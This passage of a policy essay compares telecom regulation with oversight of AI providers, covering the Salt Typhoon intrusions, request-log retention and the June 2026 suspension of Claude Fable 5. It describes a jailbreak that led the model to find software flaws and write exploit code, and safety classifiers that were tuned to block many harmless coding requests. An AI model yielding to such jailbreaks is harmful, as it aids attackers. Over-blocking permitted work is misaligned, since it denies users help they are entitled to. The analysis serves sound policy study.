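Lawrence published the essay in early 2024, months before the public learned of Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. According to Ramzanali, the group began breaking into US carriers in 2021 and reached the carriers' lawful interception systems. It could locate users and intercept the calls and texts of prominent people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance and Kamala Harris. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in November 2024 that the hackers had also stolen customers' call records and copied information covered by court-ordered requests. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reported about 80 affected providers in the United States and abroad.

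The privacy group EPIC (2025) says the hackers succeeded by exploiting the interception systems that CALEA made carriers build. But an FBI official quoted by Nextgov said these systems were not necessarily the way in. At two of the companies, the hackers had explored other parts of the network first. The interception systems may therefore have mattered more as a target than as an entry point. A foreign government can use wiretap records to learn which of its spies the FBI is watching.

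The hackers mostly used stolen passwords and known flaws that carriers had not repaired, according to Ramzanali. In *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, Gallagher (2026) reported that a study CISA commissioned in 2022 had found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks, and that CISA kept it secret for four years. Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing the study would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the attack. It is hard to know whether he is right, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses the study described, in an old signaling system, only for early reconnaissance.

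T-Mobile largely escaped. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the company's security staff found the intruders early, and that its cybersecurity chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system at a data center. This partly supports Lawrence. T-Mobile faced the same attackers in the same market, so having many carriers did not make good security impossible. If one company had run the whole network, its failure could have exposed everyone.

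On the other hand, every additional carrier adds another interception system to defend, and customers can't easily tell which carriers defend theirs well. Competition therefore gives carriers little reason to spend more on security. FCC commissioner Anna M. Gomez (2025) said in a statement that the attack had exposed "just how few incentives exist" to make companies fix such weaknesses.

In January 2025, the FCC tried to give carriers an incentive to secure their networks by interpreting CALEA as requiring it. In November the FCC (2025) rescinded that ruling and relied on carriers' voluntary commitments instead, saying it had misread the law and that the accompanying proposals would have been ineffective. Three months later, an FBI official said the threat from Salt Typhoon was "still very, very much ongoing", according to Ramzanali. Lawrence's argument failed on its condition about investment,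 and a market with many model providers would probably need binding security rules to meet that condition.

### Protecting stored requests

A provider's logs would be an even better target than call records, because they contain the requests themselves, which may include source code, medical notes or legal advice. The police do not need providers to store everyone's requests. CALEA requires carriers to be able to intercept a particular subscriber's calls once they receive an order, not to record all calls in advance. A model provider could likewise start saving one customer's requests when it received a court order, even if that customer had a zero-retention contract. The main reason to keep other customers' requests is therefore to detect misuse.

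Keeping request logs longer helps a provider detect slow attacks but exposes more data if the logs are stolen. A 30-day log can reveal an attack that develops over a week but may miss one spread over three months. If a provider handled 10 million requests a day, a thief who copied its logs would get 300 million requests under a 30-day limit and 7.3 billion under a two-year limit. Keeping everything for 30 days and only flagged requests for two years would be a reasonable compromise. If the provider flagged 1 percent of requests, the logs would hold about 70 million older requests in addition to the 300 million recent ones.

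Any rule that lets model providers keep logs of requests should also require them to protect those logs. Nextgov reported that many of the systems Salt Typhoon breached could not properly record activity, and that security agencies advised carriers to manage their equipment over a separate, isolated network. Model providers could store logs apart from the machines that run the model, encrypt them, and require two employees to approve any bulk export. A provider that could not afford these precautions should store less request data.

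## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and regulators' power to order changes

If monitoring reveals a dangerous flaw in a model, a regulator may want the provider to fix the model or take it offline. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after releasing them. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

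### From the launch on June 9 to the return on July 1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing received Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

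At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

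On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable stayed offline. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safety classifier to stop the reported technique. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluated both the old and new safeguards. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

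Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. But if each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The provider therefore also has to detect repeated attempts and suspend the account, which is one reason Anthropic keeps Fable requests for 30 days.

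The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many more, so outsiders can't judge how much the improvement hurt honest programmers. Anthropic had already deliberately set Fable's launch classifiers to block many requests it considered probably harmless.

When Fable returned, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily an attacker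 could use them, and how hard they are to find.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The government had a serious reason to act quickly. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a jailbreak that removed all of Fable's safeguards would have given the public abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon." According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

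Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. In July he told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House beforehand.

Anthropic replied in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all could write the same exploit demonstration. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

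Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, while the government published no findings. Anthropic also says CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong." If CAISI did agree, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a shutdown. But officials had to make their decision on June 12, before most of this testing, and a narrow jailbreak can be the first sign of a broader one. A pause of several days to investigate was defensible, but keeping Fable offline for 19 days called for a public explanation.

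### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep sensitive items from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. He imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a license and takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

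The main legal difficulty is that users abroad sent questions and received answers, but Fable's parameters never left the servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought BIS did not yet have that power.

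Export law also covers the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a question releases very little technology, because the user never sees the model's parameters or code. The rule on releases excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

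The Commerce Department could point to the risk of distillation by foreign developers. It could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein explains that the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyber weapon. That is a plausible reason to control those answers. To justify banning every foreign user, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's classifiers could not reliably block such answers.

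The ban was also much broader than the military intelligence rule it relied on, since it covered foreigners of every nationality and any use they made of the model. On June 23 Legion Legaltech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate reason for the suit but left open whether Commerce had the power to impose them.

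### A private order to one company

The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on June 16. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that as of June 12 the government had presented its evidence only orally. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the decision, although they would review an ordinary license application. He said the law did not require a review.

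Some secrecy was reasonable because a public description of the jailbreak would have helped attackers. But the Commerce Department could have given Anthropic the technical evidence in confidence and published a summary that left out the method. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that such guidance should explain the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other companies' models might have the same weakness.

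Critics suspected that the government was using the June order to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But officials also asked OpenAI to limit a new model to a small group at first, and they let Fable return within three weeks. The evidence gives reason for suspicion but does not establish retaliation.

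Members of both parties were uneasy about the process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, lawmakers asked what the action meant for other AI developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

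Ten days before that order, President Trump signed an executive order that rejected mandatory licensing of AI models, as Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) points out. The executive order invited developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow this process. Developers will find it hard to treat a request as voluntary if refusing could lead to a shutdown.

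### Complaints and prescribed practices under telephone law

Telephone regulators can also order a company to change its conduct, but they normally have to hear from it first. Under section 208 of the Communications Act, anyone may complain to the FCC about a carrier, even someone who has suffered no direct damage. The FCC forwards the complaint, and the carrier can either fix the problem or answer in writing. If the dispute continues, the FCC investigates. It generally has five months to decide complaints about whether a carrier's charges or practices are lawful.

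Under Section 205, the FCC may order a carrier to stop an unlawful practice and specify what the carrier must do instead, but only after giving it a full opportunity for a hearing. The FCC can begin such a case without waiting for a complaint.

A similar order for Fable might have required Anthropic to block the reported technique, retest its classifier every month and report how many harmless requests it stopped. Anthropic could have presented its comparison with other models before losing any service. A court would also have had a written decision to review.

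Five months is too long if a model is helping people attack power grids, and Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train and deploy the new classifier. Sections 205 and 208 are better suited to problems that develop gradually, such as a classifier that blocks too much honest work or a provider that ignores appeals. Telecom law has faster procedures for emergencies, such as Part 68's immediate disconnections and the FCC's two-day deadline for blocking eight robocall companies in November 2026. But those companies had already ignored several official requests, while Fable had been public for only three days.

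### Section 214 and the retirement of a model

Under Section 214, a carrier may not discontinue, reduce or impair service to a community until the FCC certifies that this will not harm the public convenience and necessity. The FCC has traditionally considered whether customers have a reasonable substitute, how much they need the service, and what it would cost the carrier to continue. Traditionally, an application took effect after 31 days for a carrier without market power and 60 days for a dominant one, unless the FCC intervened.

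Under an equivalent rule for models, OpenAI would have needed approval to shut down its Videos API in September 2026. Customers could have asked for more time or argued that no other service was a good substitute. The rule would help a hospital that had spent months testing its software with one model, because a replacement that is better on average can still fail some of the hospital's tests.

The rule would also be expensive, since old models tie up chips that providers need for new ones. If a provider retired six models a year and had to keep each one running for another 60 days, the added 360 days would be about the same as running one extra model all year. Older models may also have weaker safeguards than their replacements, so delaying their retirement could keep a known weakness in service.

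The ban on impairing a service could hinder a safety fix. Anthropic's new classifier made Fable less useful for some ordinary programming, and a customer could have argued that Anthropic needed approval before introducing it. Section 214 exempts equipment changes that do not impair the quality of service, but the classifier did impair it for those programmers. The FCC can authorize an emergency reduction in service, but the carrier has to ask for it. A model provider should be able to tighten a safeguard or withdraw a dangerous model at once and notify the regulator the same day.

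For routine retirements, a notice requirement would provide most of the benefit without requiring approval each time. Congress could set the period at 90 days, with extensions for hospitals and others that could show they needed more time to switch. Section 214 itself would probably not have helped Windsurf, because it protects service to a community, and Anthropic was still selling the same models to other customers.

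### The European power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act expressly allows the European Commission to have a model withdrawn. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties under the act, reduce a serious systemic risk that the Commission found when evaluating the model, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply with such a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

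The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. Anthropic made its June promises to the US government voluntarily, and a similar procedure could have made at least some of them enforceable.

The Commission could not use Article 93 in June because its enforcement powers over these models did not begin until August 2. The article also has no emergency procedure with deadlines, such as a temporary order that expires unless the Commission proves its case. And the Commission needs access to a model to evaluate it, but it had trouble getting access to Mythos that spring.

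A European recall would be easier to carry out than the American order in one respect, because Anthropic could identify most users in the EU from their billing addresses and internet connections and leave the model running elsewhere. Under the American order, it could not easily tell foreign nationals in the United States from Americans.

### Proposals in Congress

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive had called for such a power days before receiving the letter. Several proposals in Congress would create this power, but none had become law by early December 2026.

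The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, released in July 2026, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two stages. A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. The secretary would have to state the basis for every order and the conditions for lifting it, so an order could in effect require a particular correction. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

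Anthropic would have had a strong defense under this bill. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A risk involving a cyber weapon counts only if the model provides help that is "not otherwise publicly available." Anthropic could have argued that its model did not meet this condition, because it found that eight other models could write the same code.

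The bill might still have allowed the shutdown. A provisional order could have covered all 19 days, and Fable might have returned before the secretary had to make a formal finding. The main difference is that Anthropic would have known from the start what it had to fix. The bill would also make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid that limit by citing a less serious security risk under export law, so Congress should say whether the limit covers export controls.

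The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same month by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. It would also require developers to maintain a way to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

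*AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that a company that disobeyed a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day. Over 19 days that would come to as much as $380 million, compared with $190 million for a single continuing violation of the FRONTIER Act. The penalty for disobeying a section 205 order is $12,000 a day before adjustment for inflation, or $228,000 over 19 days, which a large model provider might choose to pay rather than comply.

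In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. They had published no text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

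The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on November 19. It would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but the sponsors were still working on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act would stop them from adding new duties on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk.

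The American and European rules could also cover different models. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. A model between the two thresholds could face a recall in Europe while American officials had no emergency power over it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

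### How hosting affects a recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours and later change it for everyone because it controlled the model. A regulator would have a harder job if the model ran in more places:

| Where the model runs | What a regulator can do | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On the provider's own API | Order one company to change or stop it | Every business that depends on the model loses it |
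| On cloud platforms as well | Order the provider and the platforms to act together | Some customers get the repaired model later |
| On competitors' machines | Send an order to each host | A host may delay or skip the fix |
| On users' own machines | Order public download sites to remove it | Private copies remain in use |

When Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, the company was still working to restore it on the cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

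The problem of private copies already arises with Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that was one of those that reproduced the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Commerce could not have recalled every copy of it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public. A regulator may therefore be tempted to act against a hosted model because it is easy to reach, but shutting it down would do little for safety if an equally dangerous model can be downloaded.

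Central hosting also makes a shutdown more disruptive. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for Fable in their sales systems, coding tools and automated agents, some of which might have automatically switched to the newest model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the same concern about business continuity under the AI Kill Switch Act.

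The June shutdown was a fairly mild test of this problem. Few businesses could have come to depend on Fable in three days, and most could go back to Opus 4.8. An order against a model that thousands of companies had used for a year, or against all of Anthropic's models at once, would have done much more damage.

Competition limits that damage. If 10,000 businesses all rely on one provider's model, a shutdown stops all of them, but if they are split equally among five providers, shutting down one provider's model stops only 2,000. But one jailbreak may work on all five providers' models. If each provider independently has an 80 percent chance of fixing it within two weeks, the chance that all five will finish in time is only 33 percent. They could improve those odds by sharing what they learn, as Anthropic has promised to do with the government.

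### How an access duty should yield to a safety order

A provider that obeys a binding safety order should have a complete defense against customers who claim a right to the model. The draft neutrality law already makes an exception for complying with other laws. Without such a defense, Anthropic could have faced export penalties for serving a Canadian customer or a discrimination claim for refusing.

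An informal request is different from an order. According to a Politico report cited by Bove, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and its chief executive resisted. Withdrawing the model from everyone would have treated customers equally. But if Anthropic had cut off only some customers to please an official, it should have had to justify that choice. Otherwise, the government could pick winners without issuing an order that anyone could challenge.

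The same concern arises when access returns in stages, as it did for Mythos 5 on June 26. Security companies on the government's list could have gained an advantage over equally careful competitors. Anthropic should not be liable for a list the government drew up, but the government should have to meet the same standards for criteria and appeals as a provider. An access law should hold the provider responsible for any further choices of its own.

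One such choice is whether to serve its own products first. Claude Code users got Fable back on July 1, while businesses that bought it through cloud platforms waited longer. The delay may have had a good technical reason, since Anthropic had to coordinate with three other companies. A regulator could accept a short delay but should question a long one, especially if a competing coding assistant lost users in the meantime.

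The order should restrict no more than the danger requires. Fable could already send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so officials could have ordered Anthropic to route all hacking-related requests there while it trained the new classifier. If they did not trust the classifiers to recognize those requests, a full suspension would have been reasonable for a few days. In either case, the regulator should check whether hospitals and other critical users have a working substitute, and allow temporary exceptions where the shutdown would be more dangerous than the flaw.

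The access duty should apply in full again as soon as the order ends. Anthropic kept its new classifier, with its extra false alarms, after June 30. If that classifier kept blocking rival coding tools' debugging work while Claude Code was exempt, Anthropic could no longer cite the order as its reason.
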